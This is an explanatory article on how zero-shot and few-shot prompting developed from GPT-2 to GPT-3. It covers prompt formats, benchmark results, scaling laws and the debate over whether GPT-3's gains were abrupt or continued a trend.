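# Zero-shot and few-shot learning from GPT-2 to GPT-3: how abruptly it arrived

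## Zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts and the two models

Zero-shot and few-shot learning are ways of getting a language model to do a task without training it on that task. A zero-shot prompt gives the model only an instruction, while a few-shot prompt also includes several solved examples. The AI company OpenAI made both methods widely known with two models, GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-2 could attempt a range of language tasks this way but did most of them badly. GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network, usually used to measure its size) and did many of the tasks well. It is hard to settle whether the change was sudden, partly because researchers used "zero-shot" in two senses, and partly because the same improvement can look steep or gradual depending on the axis used to plot it.

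### What a language model does

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (50,257 tokens for GPT-2). To produce text, the program picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats the step with the longer text. The text a user supplies at the start is the prompt, and the most text the model can take into account at once is its context length, or context window.

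Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, start from the standard way of writing this down. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

p(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Training runs the model over a large body of text and slightly adjusts its parameters to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. Loss and perplexity both measure how badly the model predicts. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely tokens.

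OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model trained only to predict the next word in 40 GB of internet text. Radford and colleagues argued that such a model might learn to do other tasks, such as translation, anyway. To do a task is to estimate the probability of an output given an input and a description of the task, and all three can be written as ordinary text. For example, the words "translate to French", an English sentence and its French version can form a single passage. A model that predicts such passages as well as possible must also predict the French part as well as possible, which is the translation task.

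In theory, a language model that predicted text perfectly would also learn the tasks demonstrated in that text. "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the GPT-2 paper, concedes that it is a large step from there to real text. It also reports preliminary experiments in which learning tasks this way was much slower than training on them directly. But real text does contain accidental examples of tasks such as translation. GPT-2's training data includes a news item that quotes a Canadian politician's French sentence and then gives the English, and a man complaining that "perfume" sounds better in French.

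### One task, posed four ways

There are several ways to ask a model to translate "The house is red" into French ("La maison est rouge"). The terms now used for them come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3.

The traditional way to adapt a language model to a task is fine-tuning. Engineers collect example pairs, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, and continue training the model on only those pairs, which changes its parameters. A model fine-tuned to translate from English then receives only the English sentence as input.

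```
The cat sleeps.     ->  Le chat dort.     (adjust the parameters)
I am hungry.        ->  J'ai faim.        (adjust the parameters)
... thousands more pairs ...
The house is red.   ->
```

A zero-shot prompt holds an instruction or some other cue and no worked example. The parameters stay as they were.

```
Translate English to French.
The house is red. =
```

A one-shot prompt adds a single worked example, again with no change to the parameters.

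```
Translate English to French.
The cat sleeps. = Le chat dort.
The house is red. =
```

A few-shot prompt holds several.

```
Translate English to French.
The cat sleeps. = Le chat dort.
I am hungry. = J'ai faim.
We leave tomorrow. = Nous partons demain.
The house is red. =
```

The GPT-3 experiments used similar prompts. For one-shot and few-shot translation, Brown and colleagues used pairs of sentences joined by an equals sign; for zero-shot, they asked for the French translation of the sentence in a question. Their few-shot translation prompts held 64 pairs, a page or two of text. On other tasks they typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fit in the context window, drawn at random from the task's training set. Where a task had separate development and test data, they tried several numbers of examples on the development data and used the best one on the test data, so the few-shot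 results depended on a little task-specific data and tuning.

A prompt does not change the model, so its effect ends when the user starts a new prompt, whereas the effects of fine-tuning last.

The worked examples often only show what form the answer should take. Brown and colleagues give the case of a person asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash. The request doesn't specify which columns the table should have or what it should contain, and a single sample would make that clear. They call the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in such cases, though they also think that zero-shot and one-shot are the fairest comparisons with how people receive instructions.

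On multiple-choice tasks, the experimenter scores the model by comparing the probabilities it gives to each option. When the model writes its own answer, the strictest rule is exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. F1 and BLEU give partial credit. F1 measures the overlap in words between an answer and a reference answer, and BLEU measures the overlap in word sequences between a translation and a reference translation.

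### Why "zero-shot transfer" had to go

Before 2020, researchers often called prompting "zero-shot transfer", whether or not the prompt contained demonstrations. Brown and colleagues dropped the term because it was ambiguous. The method was zero-shot in the sense that nobody updated the model's parameters, but the prompts often contained examples.

Radford and colleagues describe all their GPT-2 results as zero-shot, but their translation prompt contained example pairs, each an English sentence and its French translation separated by an equals sign, followed by the sentence to translate. Their question-answering prompt also began with sample questions and answers. In the terminology of 2020, both are few-shot prompts. Their summarisation prompt was zero-shot by the 2020 definition too, since it was only the article followed by "TL;DR:". GPT-2's "zero-shot" translation score is therefore more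 comparable to GPT-3's few-shot score than to its zero-shot score.

Brown and colleagues replaced the old phrase with "in-context learning", meaning that the model does a task better because of what is in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. The word "learning" suggests more than they intended, since they write that their terms are meant "to remain agnostic" on whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises one from its training.

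Later in the paper, Brown and colleagues describe a spectrum. At one end, the examples in the prompt are just like material in the training text; further along, the model recognises a familiar task in an unfamiliar format; at the far end, it learns a skill from scratch. They suspect that tasks such as unscrambling words or using a made-up word lie near the far end, while translation "clearly must be learned during pretraining" (the original training run on general text). The few-shot prompt above shows why. None of its three pairs contains the French for "house" or "red", so a model that answers correctly must have learned those words already, and the pairs served to show what the user wanted.

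### The two models side by side

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2019 | May 2020 |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Context length | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Training text | WebText: about 8 million web pages, 40 GB, almost all English | Filtered Common Crawl (60% of the mix), an enlarged WebText (22%), two collections of books (8% each), English Wikipedia (3%) |
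| Tokens seen in training | No figure in the paper; roughly 420 billion by reconstruction, with many repeats | 300 billion |
| Training compute | No figure in the paper; roughly 4 × 10²¹ operations by reconstruction | 3.14 × 10²³ operations |

GPT-2 and GPT-3 have nearly the same design. Both are transformers, neural networks in which each layer uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens when predicting the next one. Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's architecture and tokens and, apart from size, changed only the attention pattern. Half of GPT-3's layers attend only to a nearby band of tokens, while GPT-2's attend to all earlier tokens. They increased the number of layers from 48 to 96 and the units in each layer from 1,600 to 12,288.

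"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" gives a formula for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Each token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter in the forward pass, and the backward pass, which works out the adjustments, triples the total to six operations. Multiplying six by GPT-3's 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens gives 3.14 × 10²³ operations.

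The same calculation for GPT-2 needs a token count, which is poorly documented. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* establishes only that GPT-2 fell below 10²³ operations and GPT-3 above it. Other sources allow a somewhat closer estimate. *Part 1* (2020), an account by someone who tried to reproduce the smallest GPT-2, puts OpenAI's training run at 800,000 steps. Each step covered 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so the total would be about 420 billion tokens. At about four bytes per token, WebText holds around 10 billion tokens, so the model would have seen the same text about 42 times. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (2026) also arrives at 42 passes and calls the numbers shaky. The agreement may mean little, since both figures could come from the same step count, and nothing confirms that the largest GPT-2 ran for as many steps as the smallest. Training on the same text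 repeatedly was normal practice. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) criticises it as wasteful and suggests that 10 to 200 passes is a reasonable guess for papers that give no number.

On these figures, GPT-3 took about 80 times the compute of GPT-2. Halving or doubling the token estimate for GPT-2 changes that to about 160 or 40, so "about two orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100) is a fair description either way. The estimate also means that GPT-3 may have processed fewer tokens than GPT-2, though the model was larger and its text more varied. Training covered less than half of GPT-3's largest source, Common Crawl, and went through Wikipedia about three times.

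The models' training text also differed in language, which matters for English-to-French translation. Radford and colleagues had deliberately removed pages in other languages from WebText, and a check found only 10 MB of French left. About 7% of GPT-3's training text, by word count, was in languages other than English. A better French score from GPT-3 could therefore reflect this difference as well as the model's size.

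Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens from the same mix of text and with the same context length. Comparing the largest with the 1.3-billion model, which is close to GPT-2 in size, isolates the effect of size much better than comparing it with GPT-2 itself, because that comparison also changes the text, context length and prompt format.

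### Abrupt against what

GPT-3 came fifteen months after GPT-2 and had 117 times as many parameters, which is nearly seven doublings, or about one every two months. Other groups built models larger than GPT-2 in between. Brown and colleagues list models of 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, and GPT-3 was ten times the size of the largest.

Suppose, for illustration, that a score rises by 4 points with every doubling of parameters and that GPT-2 scores 20. GPT-3 then scores about 47. A scaling curve plots a score against model size or training compute, usually on a logarithmic axis, and here it is a straight line with nothing special at GPT-3. Plotted against time, the score jumps 27 points in 15 months. If the field had been gaining 5 points a year until then, GPT-3 would have arrived about four years early. That is a discontinuity, a jump ahead of the earlier trend on some measure, sized by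 the years of ordinary progress it skips. Plotted against parameters on a linear axis, the curve appears to flatten out, because half of the gain has come by 16 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the way along the axis.

The straight line is a plausible assumption, since in 2019 Radford and colleagues had already described GPT-2's gains as "log-linear" in model size. If it holds, performance can jump within a short time simply because one company paid for several doublings in size at once.

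An emergent ability is one that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so the smaller models' scores do not predict it. It would appear as a bend in the scores even with model size on a logarithmic axis. The seven smaller GPT-3 models are spaced roughly one doubling apart, but the gap from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters is almost four doublings, with no model in between. When a score rises sharply over that last interval, the points alone do not distinguish a sudden step from a steep but steady climb.

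People disagree about whether the ability to do a task from a prompt arrived abruptly between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and if so, whether it was abrupt in time, in scale or in both. Some think GPT-3 continued a trend, since scores had already been rising with model size and OpenAI made one large increase in size. Others see a qualitative break, because at GPT-3's size a few examples in a prompt could achieve what had previously required fine-tuning. Sceptics think the few-shot results were overrated, and that the examples achieved less, or taught the model less, than the scores and the word "learning" led people to believe.

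## What GPT-2 could do in 2019 without training on the task

Zero-shot results were reported before GPT-2. In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) at the software company Salesforce trained one network on ten language tasks, with every example rewritten as a question, a context and an answer. A translation exercise, for instance, started with the question "What is the translation from English to German?", so the network learned which task to do from ordinary words. It learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another on a collection of 392,702 training examples. On a different collection of the same kind, it scored 62% with no further training and 87% after fine-tuning. It also told positive from negative Amazon and Yelp reviews about 81% of the time. "Zero-shot" here meant new data for a task the network had already practised on labelled examples,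 a narrower claim than the one OpenAI would make for GPT-2.

*A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018) used no labelled examples. It addressed the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can identify what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. Trinh and Le replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and used a language model to compute which version was more probable. They usually got better results by scoring only the words after the inserted noun (here "is too big"), because the probability of the noun itself, which the model computes from only the words before it, could otherwise decide the answer.

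An ensemble of 14 models answered 63.7% of the 273 questions correctly, against 52.8% for the best earlier system and 50% for guessing. Four of the models had trained on web pages that Trinh and Le picked for sharing many phrases with the test questions. Without those four the ensemble scored 61.5%, and the best single model scored 56.4%. Trinh and Le thought their method showed "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge". A critic replied in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* (2018) that data-driven methods could not be serious models of commonsense reasoning.

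OpenAI's own precursor to GPT-2 was the first GPT, also from 2018. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a transformer on more than 7,000 unpublished books and then fine-tuned it for each task. The fine-tuned versions beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 datasets. The team also tested the model on four tasks before any fine-tuning, to find out why training on plain text helped so much. To classify a film review, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability as the next word. For exam questions about a passage, they chose the answer to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. Scores on all four tasks rose steadily during training. The researchers hypothesized that a language model learns to do such tasks because doing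 them helps it predict text.

### Learning tasks from web text

In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues tested that hypothesis with a larger model and more varied text. They saw a problem with training one model on many tasks, as McCann's group had done. Learning systems usually need hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise, and for generalising across tasks, each dataset paired with its training objective counts as only one example. The two most ambitious projects had used 10 and 17 such pairs. Building thousands of datasets by hand was impractical, so Radford and colleagues turned to the demonstrations of tasks that occur by accident in web text. They speculated that a model with enough capacity would learn tasks from these.

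The GPT-2 paper prints six passages of French and English from the training data, which show how the model could have learned to translate without being trained on the task. In one, the writer quotes "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and adds "I'm not a fool" in brackets. Another gives a French patent notice, "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement", then the words "translated to English", then "Patented without government warranty". In both cases the model has to predict the English after the French, and the surrounding text signals that a translation is coming. Five of the six passages go from French to English, which is also the direction in which GPT-2 translated better, though a hand-picked sample of six shows little.

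To collect many such demonstrations, Radford and colleagues needed text that was varied and readable. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was huge but contained a lot of gibberish. Trinh and Le had avoided this by keeping only pages that resembled their test, but Radford and colleagues did not want to assume in advance which tasks the model would face. They used pages from Reddit links that had earned at least 3 karma (Reddit's score for user approval), a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. They left out Wikipedia because many of the tests draw on it.

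### Tests that only need a probability

GPT-2 did best on tests scored from the probabilities it assigned to pieces of text, rather than from answers it wrote. All ten records in the table OpenAI published with its announcement came from such tests.

The most basic task was predicting text from a collection the model had not trained on. Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on eight standard collections, and it beat the best published result on seven, even though the earlier models had trained on the collection they were tested on. On the Penn Treebank, a small collection, GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity from 46.54 to 35.76. The comparison favors GPT-2 on the smallest collections, because the earlier models had only one or two million tokens to learn from. On the largest, the One Billion Word Benchmark, GPT-2's perplexity was 42.16, about twice the record of 21.8. The sentences in that benchmark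 are in random order, so GPT-2 could not use long stretches of context.

LAMBADA is a set of passages whose last word people can guess only if they have read at least 50 tokens of context. GPT-2 reduced the best perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6 and predicted the word correctly 52.66% of the time, up from 19%. Most of its wrong predictions were sensible ways to continue the sentence but could not end it, because GPT-2 had no indication that the word had to be the last. When Radford and colleagues blocked stop words (very common words such as "the"), accuracy rose to 63.24%, so more than 10 points of that score came from a hand-made filter. The previous best, 59.23%, came from a system that could choose only among words already in the passage.

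Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on the Winograd questions with Trinh and Le's method, and it scored 70.70%. It got 193 of the 273 questions right, 19 more than Trinh and Le's ensemble. People score above 92%. Radford and colleagues warn that the dataset is small, and with so few questions, chance can move a score by about five points in either direction. But GPT-2 is a single model whose training text was not chosen to match the test, so it is fairer to compare it with Trinh and Le's best single model under the same conditions, which scored 56.4%. Memorisation does not explain the gain either. Radford and colleagues searched the training text for eight-word sequences from the test and found only one question whose answer the surrounding text gave away. Later systems did much better, as the title of *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) suggests.

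### Tests that need an answer

GPT-2 did much worse when it had to write the answer itself. ROUGE scores a summary by comparing it with one written by a person and, like F1 and BLEU, gives partial credit. Higher is better for every score in this table.

| Task and score | What the prompt held besides the input | GPT-2 | Simple comparison | Best systems at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA), F1 | Earlier questions and answers about the passage | 55 | Level with or above three of four trained baselines | Close to the human score of 89 |
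| News summaries, average ROUGE | "TL;DR:" after the article | 21.40 | 20.98 for three random sentences | 32.75 |
| English to French, BLEU | Example pairs | 5 | Slightly worse than word-by-word substitution | No figure in the paper |
| French to English, BLEU | Example pairs | 11.5 | Better than several systems that learned without translated pairs | 33.5 for the best such system |
| Natural Questions, exact match | Example pairs | 4.1% | 1.0% for the most common answer to each type of question | 30 to 50% |

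GPT-2's most impressive result was on CoQA, a dataset of conversations about short texts. Unlike the four baselines, which had trained on more than 127,000 pairs of questions and answers, GPT-2 had trained on none. About 15% of the news articles in the test were already in its training text, but Radford and colleagues estimated that this raised its overall F1 score by no more than 1 point. A more serious doubt comes from their study of its errors, which found that GPT-2 often used simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage.

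The scoring could also penalize a reasonable answer. One passage describes how the 2008 Olympic torch went up Mount Everest, and the final question is whether the torchbearers climbed any mountains. GPT-2 answered "Everest". Of the four people who answered the same question, three said yes and one said the answer was unknown, so GPT-2's reply shares no words with theirs.

GPT-2's summaries of news articles read like summaries but scored hardly better than sentences picked at random. Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" after each article, had GPT-2 write 100 tokens, and kept the first three sentences. Averaged over three ROUGE metrics, which measure overlap with a reference summary, GPT-2 scored 21.40, three random sentences from the article scored 20.98, and the article's first three sentences scored 31.55. On ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of words, GPT-2 scored 8.27 and the random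 sentences scored 8.63. GPT-2 also got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash. When the article was about a Yemeni grandmother who had fled an air raid, GPT-2 wrote three general sentences about the war and left her out.

Yet without the "TL;DR:" cue, the score fell from 21.40 to 15.03, well below that of random sentences. Six characters were enough to change what GPT-2 was doing, though it did the new task poorly. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a prompt can make the model attempt a task.

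In translation, GPT-2 was better at writing English than at understanding French. One French test sentence says that a free hernia operation would allow a man to work again. GPT-2's translation included the words "the operation gratuity he had been promised would not allow him to travel", which are nearly grammatical but mean something close to the opposite. Translating into French, it produced broken, repetitive text. Radford and colleagues attributed its better score when translating into English to its strong command of that language. They were surprised that it could translate at all, since the 10 MB of French left in its training text was about a 500th of what researchers normally used to train translation systems without translated pairs.

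Natural Questions tests factual knowledge, with questions such as who wrote a certain book. GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of the questions correctly by exact match, but it was right on 63.1% of the 1% where it gave its answer the highest probability. Of its 30 most confident answers, 22 were correct, and several of the mistakes were the right kind of thing. It gave California as the largest US state by land area, and Janet Yellen, who had chaired the Federal Reserve until 2018, as the person who appoints the chair. Exact match is also a hard standard for people. In a footnote, Alec Radford, the paper's first author, says he got 17 of 100 questions right, then corrects this to 14.

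### Example pairs in a "zero-shot" paper

GPT-2 fell furthest behind the best systems on translation and Natural Questions, the two tasks whose prompts included solved examples and so count as few-shot in the terms of 2020. Radford and colleagues say the translation examples were meant to help the model infer the task, and the question-answering examples to show that answers should be short.

The Winograd and LAMBADA tests, like the summaries, were also zero-shot in the later sense, and the two tests used no instructions. CoQA is a mixed case because every question after the first came with earlier questions and answers about the same passage. GPT-2 needed these to interpret a question like "Why?", but they also served as examples of what an answer should look like.

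The paper does not give the number of example pairs or any score without them, so it is unclear how much they helped. Radford and colleagues did make that comparison for "TL;DR:", where removing the cue lowered the score by 6.4 points. Others have since tested how much models of this size gain from examples. GPT-2 did not fail at translation and factual questions merely because it lacked a demonstration, since it had at least a few examples and still scored 5 BLEU on translation and 4.1% on the questions.

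### Four sizes and what "log-linear" means

Radford and colleagues trained four models with the same design on the same text. The smallest matches the first GPT in size, and they use the name GPT-2 only for the largest. They report full results on LAMBADA and the Penn Treebank for all four. The LAMBADA accuracy for the largest model is the one measured with the stop-word filter.

| Parameters | LAMBADA perplexity (lower is better) | LAMBADA accuracy | Penn Treebank perplexity (lower is better) |
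|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 35.13 | 45.99% | 65.85 |
| 345 million | 15.60 | 55.48% | 47.33 |
| 762 million | 10.87 | 60.12% | 40.31 |
| 1,542 million | 8.63 | 63.24% | 35.76 |
| Previous best system | 99.8 | 59.23% | 46.54 |

OpenAI later corrected the three smaller sizes to 124, 355 and 774 million, which makes almost no difference to the curves.

The paper's abstract describes the improvement with size as "log-linear". A log-linear score goes up by the same amount every time the model doubles in size:

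score ≈ a + b × log₂(parameters)

Here b is the gain per doubling. Going from 117 to 345 million parameters is 1.56 doublings and adds 9.5 points of LAMBADA accuracy, or about 6.1 points per doubling. The next step adds 4.1 points per doubling and the last adds 3.1. These gains would be equal if the curve were exactly log-linear, so accuracy was levelling off slightly even on a logarithmic axis. A straight line on an ordinary axis would fit far worse, because the gain per 100 million extra parameters falls from 4.2 points in the first step to 0.4 in the last.

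The Penn Treebank results follow the same pattern. Each doubling of model size lowered perplexity by about 19% between the smallest model and the next, 13% between the second and third, and 11% between the third and fourth. Neither curve has a sudden jump. A reader in 2019 could reasonably have expected a larger model to do better, but how much better depended on whether the gain per doubling would keep shrinking.

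Even the smallest model in the table beat the previous records on LAMBADA, where its perplexity was about a third of the previous best, and on the Children's Book Test, in which the system picks a missing word from ten options. Much of the improvement over earlier systems must therefore have come from the transformer design and the training text rather than from size. The largest model did slightly worse than the 762-million-parameter one at picking common nouns on the Children's Book Test (93.30% against 93.45%), so more parameters did not always help.

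Radford and colleagues made the log-linear claim about tasks in general and illustrated it with plots for reading comprehension, translation, summarisation and question answering. They acknowledge that these results are much noisier than earlier measurements of how prediction improves with size, and that a language model has to reach a certain size before it beats even trivial baselines at translating or answering questions. This is clearest on Natural Questions, where the smallest model did no better than the 1.0% baseline and GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly as the smallest model. That gain is about three percentage points over nearly four doublings of model size, which makes it a weaker sign of a new ability than the ratio suggests.

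All four GPT-2 models still underfit their training text, meaning they had not learned all they could from it, and their predictions on unseen pages kept improving with more training. In its announcement, OpenAI said it expected scores on the prompted tasks to rise with more computing power and data.

Radford and colleagues found GPT-2's zero-shot performance suggestive as a research result but "still far from use-able" in practice. They considered the model competitive with trained baselines in reading comprehension, but they called its summaries "rudimentary" and had no doubt that it would do no better than chance on many practical tasks.

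## The view that GPT-3 continued a trend

People who hold this view argue that language models had been improving steadily for years as they grew larger, and that GPT-3 improved about as much as its size and training compute implied. On this view, OpenAI moved a long way along a known curve in one step. They rely mainly on loss, because it gives the cleanest curves.

### A power law for loss

Four months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a transformer's loss depends on its size, the amount of training text and the compute. They trained models from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, on as many as 23 billion tokens from an enlarged WebText. (Their count leaves out the parameters that represent the vocabulary and word positions, because the curves are cleaner without them.) For models trained on ample text until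 they stop improving, they found:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant that depends on how the text is split into tokens. This is a power law, so multiplying N by a given factor always changes the loss by the same proportion. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, a reduction of about 5%, whether the model grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion. A plot of loss against N is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

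The law for compute has the same form, with an exponent of about 0.05, provided the compute is divided well between a larger model and more text. To check whether GPT-3 fits this law, we can compare its compute with GPT-2's. GPT-3 took about 80 times as much by the rough estimate given earlier, and 80^−0.05 is 0.80, so the law implies a loss 20% lower than GPT-2's. If the estimate for GPT-2 is off by a factor of two either way, the implied drop is between 17% and 22%.

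GPT-2's perplexity on the Penn Treebank was 35.8 and GPT-3's was 20.5, so the loss fell by about 16%, from 3.58 to 3.02. That is slightly less than the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues predicted from the increase in compute. The comparison is loose, since GPT-2's training probably did not allocate compute optimally, and Kaplan and colleagues fitted their law to web pages, whereas the Penn Treebank is old newspaper text. But they also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other collections, and the loss there fell with model size at almost the same rate.

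Brown and colleagues checked the law on the eight main GPT-3 models and six tiny ones, some with as few as 100,000 parameters. They plotted the loss of all fourteen against compute. The trend continued for two more orders of magnitude of compute with "only a slight (if any) departure from the power-law".

OpenAI had also designed GPT-3 around the trend. All ten people who wrote the scaling paper also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that the best way to use ten times more compute is to make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. Brown and colleagues cite that analysis as their reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual.

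The trend was not certain to hold. Human text is never completely predictable, so loss has to level off somewhere above zero. Kaplan and colleagues also found that their scaling laws contradict one another at around 10¹² parameters and 10²⁴ operations of training compute, because a model following them would by then do better than its amount of training text allows. They estimated that this point could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3, with 1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters and 3.14 × 10²³ operations, was close enough to it that the curve could have started to flatten.

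### Sizing the jump in years

The power law leaves out the calendar, so a model can sit exactly on the curve and still be a discontinuity in time. AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology, sizes them from a long series of past records:

years ahead = (new record − value the old trend gives for that date) ÷ yearly gain on the old trend

In 2021, Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, used a chart of record perplexities on the Penn Treebank test to argue that GPT-3 continued a trend. He chose that test because it has a lot of data, and he thought other tasks showed much the same. GPT-3 is the last dip on his chart. He agreed that it was a discontinuity but "not a very shocking one", since ordinary progress would have reached the same perplexity in one or two more years.

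If GPT-3 was one or two years ahead of schedule, the field made 2.25 to 3.25 years of ordinary progress in the 15 months after GPT-2, about twice the usual pace.

The size of GPT-3's lead depends on whether the earlier trend includes GPT-2, which cut the Penn Treebank record by 23% in one step. The lead is shorter if GPT-2 is included, because the trend is then steeper, and longer if GPT-2 and GPT-3 are treated as one burst of progress. The chart supports Barnett's claim that the jump was modest, but "one or two years" is a rough estimate.

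Improvement on the Penn Treebank did not speed up with model size. The drop in perplexity per doubling of parameters had shrunk to 11% between the two largest GPT-2 models, and it was about 8% between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The training text also changed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they fit a continuing slowdown.

GPT-3's size also partly continued a trend, even though it was 117 times larger than GPT-2. The largest models of the GPT type had grown from 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 to 17 billion in early 2020, about three and a half doublings in a year. GPT-3 was another 3.4 doublings larger and arrived about three months later, so its size was roughly nine months ahead of that trend. Some of its lead on the Penn Treebank is due to this lead in size.

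### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, is the best-known defender of the idea that AI progress is mostly gradual. He argued in 2018 that extremely powerful AI will arrive only after AI that is somewhat less powerful. He expressed this as an economic prediction that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, expects the decisive changes to come abruptly. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated how quickly AI will transform the world, and GPT-3 came up as a test case.

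Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Christiano's common-sense argument that anyone who can build something impressive could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier, and that this version would still have been worth having. He also argues from history, since most technologies have improved along smooth curves, and so has British economic output, even through the Industrial Revolution. He still puts the chance of a fast transformation at about one in three.

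In 2021 Christiano said that GPT-3 was much closer to what he had expected than to what Yudkowsky's view implied. He thought the interesting claim behind GPT-3 was that scaling trends would continue, when pessimists had wrongly expected them to break "based on weak arguments". He thought people were right to be surprised by how capable the model seemed, but that they were surprised because they had expected the trend to break, and the trend itself had not changed direction. He also thought people should look at scores on individual tasks as well as perplexity, since forecasters usually extrapolate those scores. Brown and colleagues give him some support in the GPT-3 paper, where they report relatively smooth gains with size on most tasks, whether the prompt held no examples, one or many.

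One of Christiano's arguments complicates his position on GPT-3. Yudkowsky had pointed to the evolution of humans from apelike ancestors as a sudden leap in ability. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to make and use technology, and that features of a technology that nobody is optimising "change rapidly all the time". He expects smooth progress in whatever developers are trying to improve. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token, not to follow examples in a prompt. Christiano's argument therefore gives a good reason to expect a smooth loss curve, but a much weaker reason to expect few-shot scores to improve smoothly.

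### The LAMBADA record

One test, LAMBADA, lets us follow the argument between optimists and pessimists about scaling. *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016) explains that the test was made hard for language models by keeping only passages on which several simple language models had failed. The models the paper then tested did very badly, and a rule that guessed names from the passage got 7%.

Four years later, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) used LAMBADA in *Experience Grounds Language* to show that adding parameters was bringing smaller and smaller gains. *Megatron-LM* (2019) had reported a score of 66.5% for a model more than five times the size of GPT-2, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, about twice the size of that model, reached 68.0%. Bisk and colleagues argued that text alone cannot teach a system everything words mean, and that models would also need to perceive the world, act in it and take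 part in social life. The first version of their paper, published shortly before GPT-3, concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward".

Brown and colleagues quoted that line in the GPT-3 paper and responded with their own LAMBADA scores. The table shows how much model size increased at each step.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Accuracy | Doublings since the row above | Points gained per doubling | Points gained per extra billion parameters |
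|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 63.2% | | | |
| Megatron-LM | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | 66.5% | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.48 |
| Turing-NLG | Early 2020 | 17 billion | 68.0% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3, zero-shot | May 2020 | 175 billion | 76.2% | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.05 |
| GPT-3, few-shot | May 2020 | 175 billion | 86.4% | 0 | | |

The last two columns show that accuracy gained per extra billion parameters fell while accuracy gained per doubling rose. Anyone counting the cost of hardware would therefore see sharply diminishing returns, yet GPT-3's zero-shot score rose faster than the trend from the two previous models. In a revision of their paper after GPT-3 came out, Bisk and colleagues called the 8-point gain impressive, noted that about a quarter of the test was still unsolved, and argued that further scaling would bring further gains, "but the slope of the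 increase is quickly decreasing". That is true when accuracy is plotted against parameters, but false for these four models when it is plotted against doublings. The power law also predicts diminishing returns per parameter, so seeing them does not show that the trend was ending.

Some of the differences between the rows have causes other than size. Separate organisations trained these models on different text, and the stop-word filter added more than 10 points to GPT-2's score. Brown and colleagues also found that a significant minority of the LAMBADA passages appeared to be in GPT-3's training text, although their analysis suggests this had a negligible effect on the score.

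The last step in the table is a different kind of improvement, because the model stayed the same and only the prompt changed. For the few-shot test, Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put solved ones in the prompt. This let GPT-3 infer that the answer was exactly one word, which GPT-2's prompts had not indicated, and raised its accuracy by 10 points. More than half of the rise from Turing-NLG's 68.0% to GPT-3's 86.4% therefore comes from the new format, not from scale.

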